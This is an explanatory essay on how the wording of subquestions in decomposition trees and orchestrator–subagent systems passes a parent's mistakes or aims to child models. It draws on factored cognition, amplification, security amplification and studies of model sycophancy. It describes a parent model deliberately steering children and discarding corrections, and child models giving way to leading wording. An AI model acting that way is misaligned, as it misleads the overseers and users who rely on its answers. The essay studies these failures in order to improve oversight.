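# How the wording of subquestions carries a parent's errors and aims down a decomposition tree

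## What does the wording of a question carry down a decomposition tree?

A decomposition tree splits a question into subquestions, which may be split again, then combines the answers level by level to answer the original question. Separate people or language models answer the subquestions, usually without seeing one another's work. AI safety researchers proposed these trees to supervise reasoning too long for any one person to follow. Commercial AI products now build them when one model hands parts of a job to others.

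Each person or model call in the tree is a node, which receives a question and either answers it or splits it into subquestions. The node that writes a subquestion is the parent, and the node that receives it is the child. In recomposition, the parent combines its children's answers into its own. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a non-profit that studied this way of working, gives an example in which the top node is asked for 351 × 5019. It sends out "What is 300 * 5019?" and "What is 50 * 5019?" and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. It then sends out one more subquestion to add those to the remaining 5,019, and replies 1,761,669.

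A parent splitting an arithmetic problem has almost no choice in how to word the subquestions, and nothing in "What is 300 * 5019?" hints at a preferred answer. Most questions worth splitting allow far more choice.

### Factored cognition, amplification and isolation

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks for workers with little context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes these workers as agents "who don't know the big picture". In a talk on the project, Ought (2018) gave each worker a workspace with one question, a scratchpad and a budget for subquestions, and suggested a limit of about 15 minutes. Notes later added to the talk describe factored cognition as the research question of whether, and how, complex thinking can be split into small, meaningful pieces.

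Amplification makes a more capable system by letting an overseer delegate subquestions to many copies of a weaker one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes this process with a human expert H and a machine learner X. H receives a question and writes a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and a copy of X answers each. H then uses the replies to answer the original question. X trains to reproduce the answers of the whole team, which gives H better assistants for the next round. This training discards the tree and uses only pairs of questions and final answers, so X can retain the effect of a subquestion's wording on a final answer after the subquestion is gone.

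Both schemes deliberately keep the workers apart. In Ought's design, a workspace receives only its question and the answers to its own subquestions. Together with the time limit, this prevents hidden state from building up. Short messages also make the work easier to automate and reduce one class of security problems, although Ought expected to need somewhat longer ones in practice. Ought added in a later tutorial that explicit steps are easier to supervise. Separate workers may also be somewhat independent of one another, which affects how far anyone can trust the combined answer.

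Builders of AI agents have adopted the same arrangement for more practical reasons, such as keeping each model's working text short and running jobs in parallel. They call the parent an orchestrator and the child an executor or subagent. In the agent software that Anthropic documents, a subagent ordinarily starts with the subquestion and some fixed instructions, but none of the parent's conversation. The parent passes it only one string of text, the prompt. A subagent can also create subagents, so a node in the middle of the tree is both child and parent.

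The question is therefore the only thing that isolation cannot keep from the child. The parent writes it after reading, guessing and perhaps reaching a conclusion. The wording channel is the influence a parent has on a child's answer through how it phrases a subquestion, as distinct from which subquestion it asks.

### An invented example: the bridge

The following case is invented. A town council asks a model whether to replace the Mill Lane bridge. The parent skims the engineering records, learns that contractors repaired the north pier in 2019, sees a 2024 report of cracks, and concludes that the repair has failed. It is wrong. The cracks are in the deck at the south end, and the pier is sound. The parent now wants a child to look into the repair, and might write any of these:

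- Neutral: "Did the 2019 repair of the Mill Lane bridge hold or fail, and why?"
- Presupposing: "Why did the 2019 repair of the Mill Lane bridge fail?"
- Leading: "Didn't the 2019 repair of the Mill Lane bridge fail?"

A child given the neutral wording can infer that somebody repaired the bridge in 2019 and that the parent wants to know how the repair has fared. It cannot infer what the parent believes, or even that replacement is being considered. The wording still assumes a single repair that either held or failed. If the pier had held and a bearing had not, the child would have to reply that neither word fits. Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree, and this version counts as neutral because the records support its assumptions.

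The presupposing wording shows the child that the parent regards the failure as settled, but not why. The parent may have seen an inspection that the child's own search will not turn up, or it may have misread a report about another part of the bridge, and it would word the question the same way in either case. A child that searches the records and finds the pier described as sound has to decide whether to believe the records or the question. If the parent was wrong, a child with no records to check might reply that the river probably scoured the foundation, which is reasonable given only the question but repeats the parent's mistake.

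The child can answer the leading wording with a plain yes or no, so it can say that the repair held without first disputing the question. But the wording also conveys the parent's expectation, and the child cannot tell whether that expectation rests on evidence or on a wish to see the bridge replaced.

Suppose the parent sent the presupposing version and the child blamed scour. At recomposition, the parent reads an explanation of why the repair failed and assumes that a separate worker has looked into the failure, so it mistakes its own guess for evidence. If the child had split the question further, into "Was it scour that made the repair fail?" and "Was it poor concrete that made the repair fail?", each grandchild would have received the mistake as well. If both had honestly answered no, the child would quite possibly have looked for a third cause, when it should have concluded that the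 repair had not failed.

### What the words can carry

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted and any direct answer appears to accept. The standard way to find one in a statement is the negation test, which checks which of the statement's implications survive when it is negated. "It was scour that made the repair fail" implies that the repair failed and that scour did some damage. "It wasn't scour that made the repair fail" still implies that the repair failed, but no longer that scour did any damage, so the failure is the presupposition. The presupposition also survives when the statement is turned into a question or put after "if", which is how it could pass from the child question to the grandchildren.

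The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes some limits of the test. The test is awkward to apply to a word like "too", and some inferences survive negation but disappear in other constructions. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. The encyclopedia therefore recommends trying several constructions. It also lists many ordinary expressions that carry presuppositions, including "stop", "know", "before" and simple descriptions with "the". "Has the deck stopped sagging?" presupposes that the deck used to sag, and "How deep is the corrosion?" presupposes that there is some.

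A question is neither true nor false, so logicians define what it presupposes through its answers. According to Belnap and Steel, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a teaching page from Eastern Illinois University, gives the example "Why did Rex start the fire?" Every direct answer amounts to "Rex started the fire because…" and so grants that Rex did it. "Why did the 2019 repair fail?" has the same form, so every direct answer grants that the repair failed. A child that disagrees has to give what logicians call a corrective answer, one that denies the presupposition. If the parent has also told it to return only a one-line cause, it can't do that without disobeying. The child may instead adjust its own beliefs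 to fit what the parent has assumed, which linguists call accommodation.

A leading question is one whose phrasing signals which answer the asker expects or wants. Lawyers use the term in much the same way. The US federal rule that restricts leading questions doesn't define them, and according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Is a closed ended question inherently a leading question*, most courts borrow a dictionary definition, under which a leading question is one that suggests the answer. Nolo's *Leading Question Definition* gives the example of asking a witness whether the defendant didn't appear to be going too fast "in the limited visibility". The proper version is three separate questions, about the speed, the visibility, and how far the witness could see. The improper version also presupposes that visibility was limited, which shows that a single question can both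 lead and presuppose.

A question's wording can be loaded even if the question contains no disputed assumption and doesn't push towards yes or no. The parent could call the 2019 work a repair, a refurbishment or a patch, and all three might be fair descriptions of the same job. The Pew Research Center, which runs opinion surveys, treats word choice as critical to ensuring that all respondents understand a question in the same way. How much word choice changes a language model's answer has to be measured.

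Any such movement may reflect good reasoning by the child. Sher and McKenzie argue in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that people tend to describe a thing by whichever of its features stands out to them, so they are more likely to mention the success rate of an impressive research team than that of a weak one, even if the two have identical records. A listener who hears "success rate" therefore learns something about the speaker's opinion, although the failure rate would have described the same record. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two wordings information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them supports no inference that matters to the decision. Their argument is strongest for descriptions of a single attribute, and the entry leaves open whether it extends to choices between gambles. A child that becomes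 more pessimistic on reading "patch" may be correctly inferring its parent's opinion from the word, and a more perceptive child could infer more.

The last device is the false added detail, where the parent inserts a description that changes which thing it is asking about. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports an orchestrator that had to find the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*. It assumed the title belonged to a film and told its executor to look for the most notable film or short film of that name. In the bridge case, the parent might have written "the Mill Lane railway bridge". If the town had one, the child could return an accurate, well-sourced account of a bridge the council never mentioned. Someone would have to compare the subquestion with the question the parent received to find the error, because the answer would fit the subquestion.

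### Three other routes of influence

A parent can also bias the result through its choice of subquestions, even if it words each one neutrally. Christiano and colleagues split a comparison of two public transit designs into their usefulness, total cost and possible risks. A parent that left out the risks would skew the comparison, and rewording the other two subquestions would not restore the missing one. Similarly, the bridge parent could ask what the old bridge costs to maintain but not what a new one costs to build.

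A parent can also pass background notes openly, separate from the question. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an agent system whose delegation call has one field for the task instruction and an optional one for context from earlier attempts. In the system behind *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the orchestrator can attach read-only files to a task, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with their counterexamples. Such notes may be just as mistaken as a loaded question, but because they are kept separate, a reviewer can read them, remove them or give the same ones to every child. This separation is lost when the instruction and background are combined in a single prompt. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that in a system of this kind, specifying the task correctly depends on the orchestrator's language, with no typed contract as a fallback.

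The remaining route is recomposition, where the parent decides how much weight to give each answer. In the transit example, this requires value judgments about which risks are acceptable. The parent can also reject an answer. Stojanovska and colleagues quote an orchestrator that concluded "Subagent is wrong" after its executor dated a novel to 2016, because the orchestrator thought it remembered 2022.

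To isolate the effect of wording, an observer would change only the phrasing, keep the choice of subquestion, the notes and the recomposition fixed, and compare the child's answers. Wording can't always be cleanly separated from the choice of subquestion. "Why did it fail?" asks for a cause, while the neutral version first asks whether there is anything to explain, and the film wording asks about a different object. Both still count as wording problems here because the parent had a suitable subquestion in mind but phrased it badly.

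### Honest error and deliberate steering

The subquestion "Why did the 2019 repair fail?" could come from a parent that misread a report about cracks, or just as easily from one that knows the pier is sound and wants the council to buy a new bridge. The child receives the same words in both cases, so it can't tell which parent wrote the subquestion by reading it more closely.

An honest parent has no stake in its mistake. If the child replies that the repair held, the parent has reason to recheck the records, and its errors in other subquestions need not all favour replacement. A parent with an aim can choose innocent-looking wording, repeat the same slant across many children, and drop an unwelcome correction at recomposition. A remedy that works well on honest error, such as inviting children to object, may achieve little against a parent that is free to ignore the objections.

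The early literature is mostly about honest mistakes. Ought warns that a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and that failures may go unnoticed when each step looks reasonable on its own and nobody sees the whole. Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in training the copies of X only to solve the problem in front of them, because nobody then has to manage incentives or conflicting preferences. In their basic setup, the parent is a human expert. But they also expect that a sufficiently sophisticated X might take over finding useful subquestions, and in agent systems a model already does this. Whether the copies have aims of their own then matters when they write questions as well as when they answer them.

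## Which kinds of independence do factored cognition and amplification assume?

Isolating the workers in a tree does not make them independent in every sense that matters. The word can refer to at least three properties:

- Separate contexts: no child sees what another child received or wrote.
- Independent errors: learning that one child is wrong does not make it more likely that another is wrong.
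- Independence from the parent: a child would give the same answer if the parent believed something else but was looking into the same matter.

Isolation guarantees only that the children work in separate contexts. Suppose the council's model sends "Why did the 2019 repair of the Mill Lane bridge fail?" to two children who never see each other's work. Both may blame scour because the question presupposes that the repair failed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the parent words its question neutrally 90% of the time, and each child is then wrong 5% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the question presupposes the failure, and each child is wrong 80% of the time. For any given wording, the two children err independently. Over many such questions, each child is wrong 12.5% of the time, so independent errors would coincide in about 1.6% of cases. They actually coincide in 6.6%,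 because both children receive the same loaded question.

Children can also share an error that did not come from the parent. Two children who consult the same faulty inspection report will both be wrong about the pier, whatever the parent thinks.

A child is independent of its parent if the parent's beliefs don't causally affect its answer, even if their conclusions are correlated. If the pier is sound, a careful parent and a careful child will both conclude that it is, and their agreement is no cause for concern. The concern is a child that would have answered differently if the parent had misread the records, even though the bridge and the child's own evidence were the same. When a child in a fresh context looks into a given matter without background notes, the parent's belief can affect its answer only through the wording of the question. The belief then has no effect if the parent would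 word the question the same way whatever it believed, or if the child would give the same answer however the question was worded, but isolating the child doesn't ensure either condition.

### What each use of an answer requires

Ought's practical reasons for using small workspaces are that they make work easier to supervise and automate. These reasons require only that workers have separate contexts, so they hold even if every worker in the tree makes the same mistake.

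Combining answers to different subquestions needs less independence than one might expect. In *Odds Law*, a mathematical account of combining unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) considers a result that is right only if every step is right. However the errors are related, the result's failure rate is at least that of the worst step and at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. If ten steps each fail 1% of the time, the result fails between 1% and 10% of the time. With independent errors it fails 9.6% of the time, near the top of that range. Shared errors would help, because if all ten steps always failed together, the result would fail only 1% of the time.

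Shared errors do harm when the parent uses one answer to check another. If the parent asks several children the same question and takes the majority answer, their errors must not coincide. If it uses a single child's reply to check its own conclusion, that reply must not be derived from the conclusion. The second case involves only one child, so asking whether the children's errors are independent of each other would not reveal this dependence.

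Aksu calculates that if a checker accepts correct answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by β/α. An answer that is right 55% of the time has odds of about 1.22 to 1, and a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises these to 4.89 to 1, or 83%. The calculation holds only if the checker's errors are independent of the answerer's, given whether the answer is correct. A child that reads "Why did the 2019 repair fail?" and accepts that the repair failed whether or not it did has α equal to β, so its reply doesn't change the odds that the repair failed.

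Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. Aksu also proves that a series of checkers working from the same evidence cannot reach a more reliable decision than the best one that evidence allows. Children with no records to search are close to this position, because they have only the question and what they learned in training, and copies of one model learned the same things.

### Reliability amplification

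In 2016 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the paper on amplification, described a way to make delegation more dependable. Naive delegation compounds the risk of failure. If ten steps each have a 1% risk, the result has a risk of nearly 10%, and several more rounds make failure almost certain. Reliability amplification is the task of turning an agent that usually behaves well into one of similar ability that fails much less often.

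Christiano models the agent as following a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The proposed remedy is to draw three agents, let them talk for a while, and have each propose an action. The agents then vote by approval, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If ε is 1%, two or three of the three agents are adversarial in about 0.03% of draws, and voting cannot prevent failure in those. Exactly one is adversarial in about 2.9% of draws. If the system picked one of the three proposals at random, it would choose the bad one in a third of these cases, and the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The system improves on this only if the two benign agents recognise each other, or a good proposal, more often than chance. If they always do, only the draws with two or more adversaries fail, and the failure rate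 drops from ε to the order of ε².

Christiano considered this the best case. With imperfect recognition, the failure rate would more likely stay proportional to ε, hopefully with a small constant. Voting also cannot bring the failure rate below 1% if 99 of 100 possible answers are good but benign agents cannot agree on which to choose. And a single adversary much cleverer than the other two agents could sway them.

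This scheme deliberately gives up separate contexts by having its agents read one another's arguments. It assumes instead that whether one agent turns bad is independent of whether the others do.

The plan was to alternate delegation, which adds ability, with voting, which restores reliability. Delegation multiplies the failure rate by a constant, while voting at best roughly squares it, so alternating them works only if the rate starts low enough. With ten-way delegation, a failure rate of 0.1% rises to about 1%, and the vote lowers it to 0.03%. A rate of 1% rises to 9.6%, and the vote lowers it only to 2.6%.

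All of this assumes that an agent fails by chance, not because of the input it receives. Christiano's example is a person who, one day in a million, has an irresistible urge to destroy everything. A large group of such people is very unlikely to contain two who have the urge on the same day. In reply to readers, he confirmed that a benign policy has to be benign on every input. One of those readers had pointed out that the scheme makes matters worse on any question that an agent is very likely to fail. If four children in five accept the false presupposition about the bridge, a majority in a group of three will accept it about 90% of the time.

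The same reader wondered why an agent that behaves well on every input would ever fail by chance. The objection is fair for language models, whose failures depend heavily on their input. Random sampling does cause some errors that a second attempt avoids, and the vote is suited to correcting those.

### Errors that belong to the question

Engineers met this problem earlier in systems that run two separately written programs side by side. *Reasoning about the Reliability* explains why the chance that both fail is not simply the product of their failure rates. When one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is difficult, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

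Language models show the same pattern on estimation questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), two copies of a model deviated from the model's average answer to a question almost independently, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. That average was often wrong, and different models erred in the same direction on the same questions. On one data set their errors correlated at 0.83, or 0.69 after adjusting for the size of the quantity. Pooling 15 models on that data set did not reduce the bias at all, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this shared error. Copies of a model can therefore vary independently around their average answer to a question and still share most of their error.

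Models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When the 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities rise.

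No parent wrote the questions in these experiments. They measure the error that models share when they are all asked the same question with no attempt to influence them, and loaded wording could add to that error. Rewording alone may not remove it. In tests on model-written programs, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that majority voting captured less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Varying the prompt contributed little, and combining different models helped most.

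The assumption of independent errors has held up best where no parent worded the subquestions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs and more than a million moves. Each call made a single move, and the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead. Every call used the same template, which gave the rules and a winning strategy, and only the previous move and the position of the discs changed. In two trial runs over 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both, and the full run finished without an error.

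Even there, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. In an analysis that kept long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding such replies removed some of the excess. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing the prompt might help in other tasks, since the fixed wording of even a neutral template may cause a few shared errors.

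### Security amplification

Christiano used a separate name, security amplification, for the problem of inputs that make every copy fail. The task is to combine many cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An attack is a message or series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Christiano remarked that showing ten copies of a person the same argument would just produce ten copies that all behave badly.

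"Why did the 2019 repair fail?" is much milder than that. A child that accepts its presupposition is still honest and trying to help. But the question defeats voting as an attack does, because every copy that reads it tends to err in the same direction.

The hope behind security amplification is that splitting a query (Christiano's word for anything one can ask over a text channel) makes it safer. The argument runs as follows:

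1. Among all the queries that would subvert a single agent, one is the simplest. Call its complexity kᴬ.
2. A group can break any query into simpler ones, and those into simpler ones still, until it reaches foundational queries of complexity k⁰ that nobody can split further.
3. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, no foundational query is complex enough to be an attack.
4. An attacker therefore needs a more complex query to subvert the group than to subvert one member. Building groups out of groups raises the bar again.

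The argument fails if a piece can be more complex than the whole it came from, so it needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to pick a query at random. The person might type random characters or ask about something that happened to them. Half the time, though, they pick some other query by the same process and then choose at random one of the subqueries that would come up in answering it. Write µ(Q) for the probability that they end up with the query Q. The complexity of Q is then

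k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and halving the probability adds one bit. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits.

Now take a subquery Q′, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the queries that could have led to it. Suppose that each query has N subqueries. The person takes the subquery route half the time, starts from Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding up over the possible parents gives

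µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The subquery Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when µ(Q) is less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. µ(Q)'s share of that sum is also the probability that Q is the parent, as judged by an onlooker who saw only Q′ and knew how people pick queries. So a subquery is sure to be simpler if the onlooker cannot guess its parent with much confidence. With 16 subqueries per query, the limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so the guarantee requires each subquery to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

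Christiano's example of a subquery that does this is "when did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for some event. The parent question might be whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or it might be whether the event resulted from the Spanish flu, and the person answering cannot tell which.

Christiano did not apply the condition to leading wording. Applying it here means counting both the original question and what the node has concluded so far as the parent. Suppose that "Did the 2019 repair of the Mill Lane bridge hold or fail, and why?" could have come from any of 64 equally likely parents, among them councils, insurers and auditors with various opinions of the repair. An onlooker would guess the right parent one time in 64, so the question discards 6 bits, one more than the condition requires. Now suppose the parent writes "Didn't the 2019 repair fail, leaving replacement as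 the only safe choice?", which only two equally likely parents would write. This question discards only 1 bit. The inequality then guarantees only that µ(Q′) is at least a sixteenth of µ(Q), so the child's question could be up to 4 bits more complex than its parent's.

A question that doesn't meet this definition is not necessarily dangerous. The person in the thought experiment might reach it by another route, in which case it could still be simpler than its parent. Christiano also expected a better definition to replace this one. Useful detail also counts against a question. Naming the Mill Lane bridge rules out nearly every unrelated parent, even though a child sent to search the records needs the name.

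Passing the test does not make a question neutral, either. "Why do people use only a tenth of their brains?" could come from thousands of different parents, so it reveals very little about any of them, but it falsely presupposes that people use only a tenth of their brains. The condition limits how much of a particular parent's thinking reaches the child, but does not keep out mistakes that most parents would make.

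### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

Even simple queries are safe only if someone can establish that they contain no attacks. Christiano estimated that a person producing one query every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people about two million. People deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random queries seemed easy. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and was unsure where in between attacks would start to appear.

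In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders calculated that a set of between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ inputs corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, or to arbitrary phrases of 2 to 7 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. For images, the equivalent is 6 to 24 pixels in 16 shades of grey. Saunders calls a worker restricted to such a set a low-bandwidth overseer. The restriction applies to both the question it receives and the answers to its own subquestions. A high-bandwidth overseer can read any request in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it.

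To work within such limits, Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which a message can contain pointers to other messages. A worker can pass on a long document, or a list of a thousand names, without looking at it. The bridge parent might send "Did [repair] hold or fail?" and leave the child to open the pointer or hand it to someone else.

According to Saunders, one corrupted copy of a high-bandwidth overseer can easily spread the corruption to others, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is that at least one goes wrong. A low-bandwidth overseer faces so few possible inputs that a lookup table listing its response to each could replace it. In principle, an inspector could then compare the entries for two wordings of the same question. But a low-bandwidth overseer can't use skills that people exercise only when they see a whole task. For instance, it would have to translate a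 sentence without reading all of it. Saunders concluded that Christiano's optimism applied mainly to the low-bandwidth version, and became more nervous about the approach as a result.

Much of the apparent promise of factored cognition is in the high-bandwidth version, in which people read normal questions and use common sense. Today's agent systems are also high-bandwidth, because their orchestrators write whole paragraphs of instructions, so the security argument gives them little support even if it is sound. Short questions also aren't necessarily neutral. The presupposing question about the Mill Lane repair has 11 words, and the neutral version has 14.

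### Doubts about the scheme

Christiano later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. Readers raised more general doubts. One asked whether these mechanisms rely on independent results, since nobody can usefully combine three identical agents. Another compared the approach to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents and saw no reason why it would behave well. Christiano had conceded part of this. If a group asks what the user wants, and then which action is best by those values, these two harmless-looking questions can produce a system that single-mindedly pursues a mistaken account of the user's wishes.

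Another critic distinguished errors that an honest worker can spot from errors that it can't. Voting should remove nearly all errors of the first kind, but a small error of the second kind would reappear in thousands of copies, in many different forms, at the next round of training. A false presupposition could be either kind, depending on whether the child has records to check. As of late 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists two questions as open, namely which tasks people can usefully decompose and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they do.

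The security argument also assumes that the workers who write subqueries are careful and well-meaning. Under meta-execution, the text a worker reads depends partly on the outside input and partly on how other workers have repackaged it. Christiano hoped that this repackaging would make an outsider's attack harder to deliver. But when the mistake or aim is the parent's own, the repackaging passes it to the child.

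## How far does the wording of a question move a language model's answer?

A loaded subquestion does harm only if the child responds to its wording. Researchers have measured how strongly language models respond to wording, mostly in 2026 and mostly with single questions like those users ask chatbots.

Psychologists had already studied the effect in people. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. Students who read "smashed" gave higher speeds, and a week later more of them reported seeing broken glass, although the film showed none. In 1975 Loftus got a similar result with a false presupposition. The film showed no barn, but people who were asked how fast a car was going when it passed the barn were later more likely to remember one than people whose question didn't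 mention it. In both studies, most people who read the loaded wording still answered correctly about the glass or the barn.

People differ in how suggestible they are, so even a question that misleads many witnesses will leave some who contradict it. Copies of one model are equally suggestible, so a wording that misleads one will tend to mislead most of the others.

### Statements and questions

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether models flatter and agree more when a user states a claim than when the user asks about it. They started with 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. A language model turned each question into ten statements of the same claim or its opposite, which varied in how certain they sounded and whose view they expressed. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to the questions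 and statements. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Among the statements, a bare claim drew the least sycophancy, "I believe" drew more, and "I am convinced" drew the most. Views in the first person also had a larger effect than the same views attributed to "the user".

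This is fairly good news for decomposition, because a parent that asks a question avoids most of the effect. But the experiment's questions were neutral, and a parent can easily put a statement before its question, as in "The 2019 repair failed. What was the cause?" The scores also combine agreement with flattery and conflict avoidance, so they don't measure how often a model changed its answer. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own experiments, says the effect has yet to be tested on questions that have a correct answer.

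Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured changes in the answer itself. They took a prompt, added a sentence that pushed towards one answer or away from it, and let the model reply with a single word. For yes/no questions, their score is

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | push towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | push away from yes) + τ)],

where each P is the share of prompts on which the model answers yes, and τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A model that ignores the push scores 0. One that says yes to 60% of prompts when pushed towards yes and 30% when pushed away scores 0.3, and a tenfold difference scores 1. The score compares two opposite pushes, so it captures the whole swing between them and not the distance from a neutral question.

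Six models answered 500 prompts from each of three collections, and nearly all the average scores were positive. On moral disputes from Reddit, the averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Scores were higher when the models had to choose the better of two answers to a question. Mistral averaged 1.35 on this task and reached 5.97 in one condition. Scores that high inflate the averages, and they are possible only if the model never chose the first answer when pushed away from it, leaving only τ in the denominator.

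Instructions shifted answers most consistently, and pushes phrased as questions were much weaker in the cases that Bhalla and Gligorić describe. When Llama 4 Scout compared answers, strongly worded instructions scored 1.83, a ratio of nearly 70, while questions had practically no effect (−0.003 to 0.055). For Gemma 3 4B on contested yes/no questions, pushes phrased as questions scored between 0.10 and 0.32, so they at most doubled the rate of agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved against the push on those contested questions. It scored −0.969 when the push was a question expressing high certainty, meaning that it said yes about nine times as often when pushed towards no.

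### Tag questions

A tag question makes a claim and then asks for confirmation, as in "The repair failed, right?" Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested tag questions on 106 models, the newest from autumn 2026, and found that many of the recent ones agree less. One might expect moderately more agreement, since a tag question lies between a question and a statement.

The test used 20 personal decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh put each prompt in a fresh conversation with no other instructions and required a yes or no answer. He asked about both options in every decision, so a model's own preference for one option cancels out. The table gives the average percentage of yes answers to a neutral question and to the same proposal with a confident or tentative tag.

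| Neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

The confident tag significantly lowered agreement in 35 models and raised it in 8, compared with asking "Is Luna the better choice?" Older models tended to agree more often with the tag, and newer ones less often. Agreement rose 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but fell 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and it rose 7 points for Claude 3 Haiku but fell 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Not every developer's models followed this pattern. DeepSeek v3.2, for example, agreed 21 points more often with the tag.

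Newer models that resist a leading "right?" can still be swayed by other wordings. Claude Fable 5 said yes to 51% of the neutral questions, 19% of those ending in "right?" and 65% of those ending in "maybe?". When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average, including in the models that resisted "right?" most. Saying "I've settled on Luna" reveals the user's preference at least as clearly as adding "right?" does, so these models seem to react to the wording rather than to the pressure behind it.

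The size and even the direction of the tag's effect also depend on the neutral question used for comparison. 81 models agreed significantly less under the confident tag than when asked "Should I go with Luna?", and none agreed more. When the neutral question named both options, the average effect almost disappeared. The test can't distinguish a no from a refusal to choose. A reader checked 47 longer replies that began with "no" and found that 24 were refusals or said that it depends.

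If a parent needs an independent answer, a child that resists its wording is no better than one that agrees with it. When adding "right?" makes the child less likely to confirm that the repair failed, the child is still responding to the wording, and it will do so even when the repair did fail. The parent can't easily correct for this because the direction of the effect varies with the model and the exact phrase.

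In Parikh's results, the tentative tag drew more agreement than the confident one in nearly every model, whereas greater certainty brought more agreement for the statements that Dubois and colleagues tested. Part of the reason may be that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "might Luna be better?", to which a model can reasonably say yes for either name. Training also contributes. In four openly published training pipelines, the models showed no clear difference between the two tags before they were trained to act as assistants, and a difference of 10 to 28 points afterwards.

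### Claims attached to factual questions

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 42,608 factual questions with short, definite answers. The models answered the questions first without a suggestion and then with a right or wrong answer suggested in 21 different ways. Because the questions have definite answers, readers can tell whether a model was wrong to give way, which they couldn't do with questions of taste.

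Every model did better with right suggestions and worse with wrong ones. The largest drop came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28 when X was wrong. A model could take that wording literally and report what "we" think, so the figure probably overstates how many models were persuaded. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field caused the next largest drop, 0.16.

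How confident the user sounded also mattered, and "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording. The user's claimed expertise and pressure not to let the user down made little difference. Within each of these groups, rewording changed accuracy by at most 0.02.

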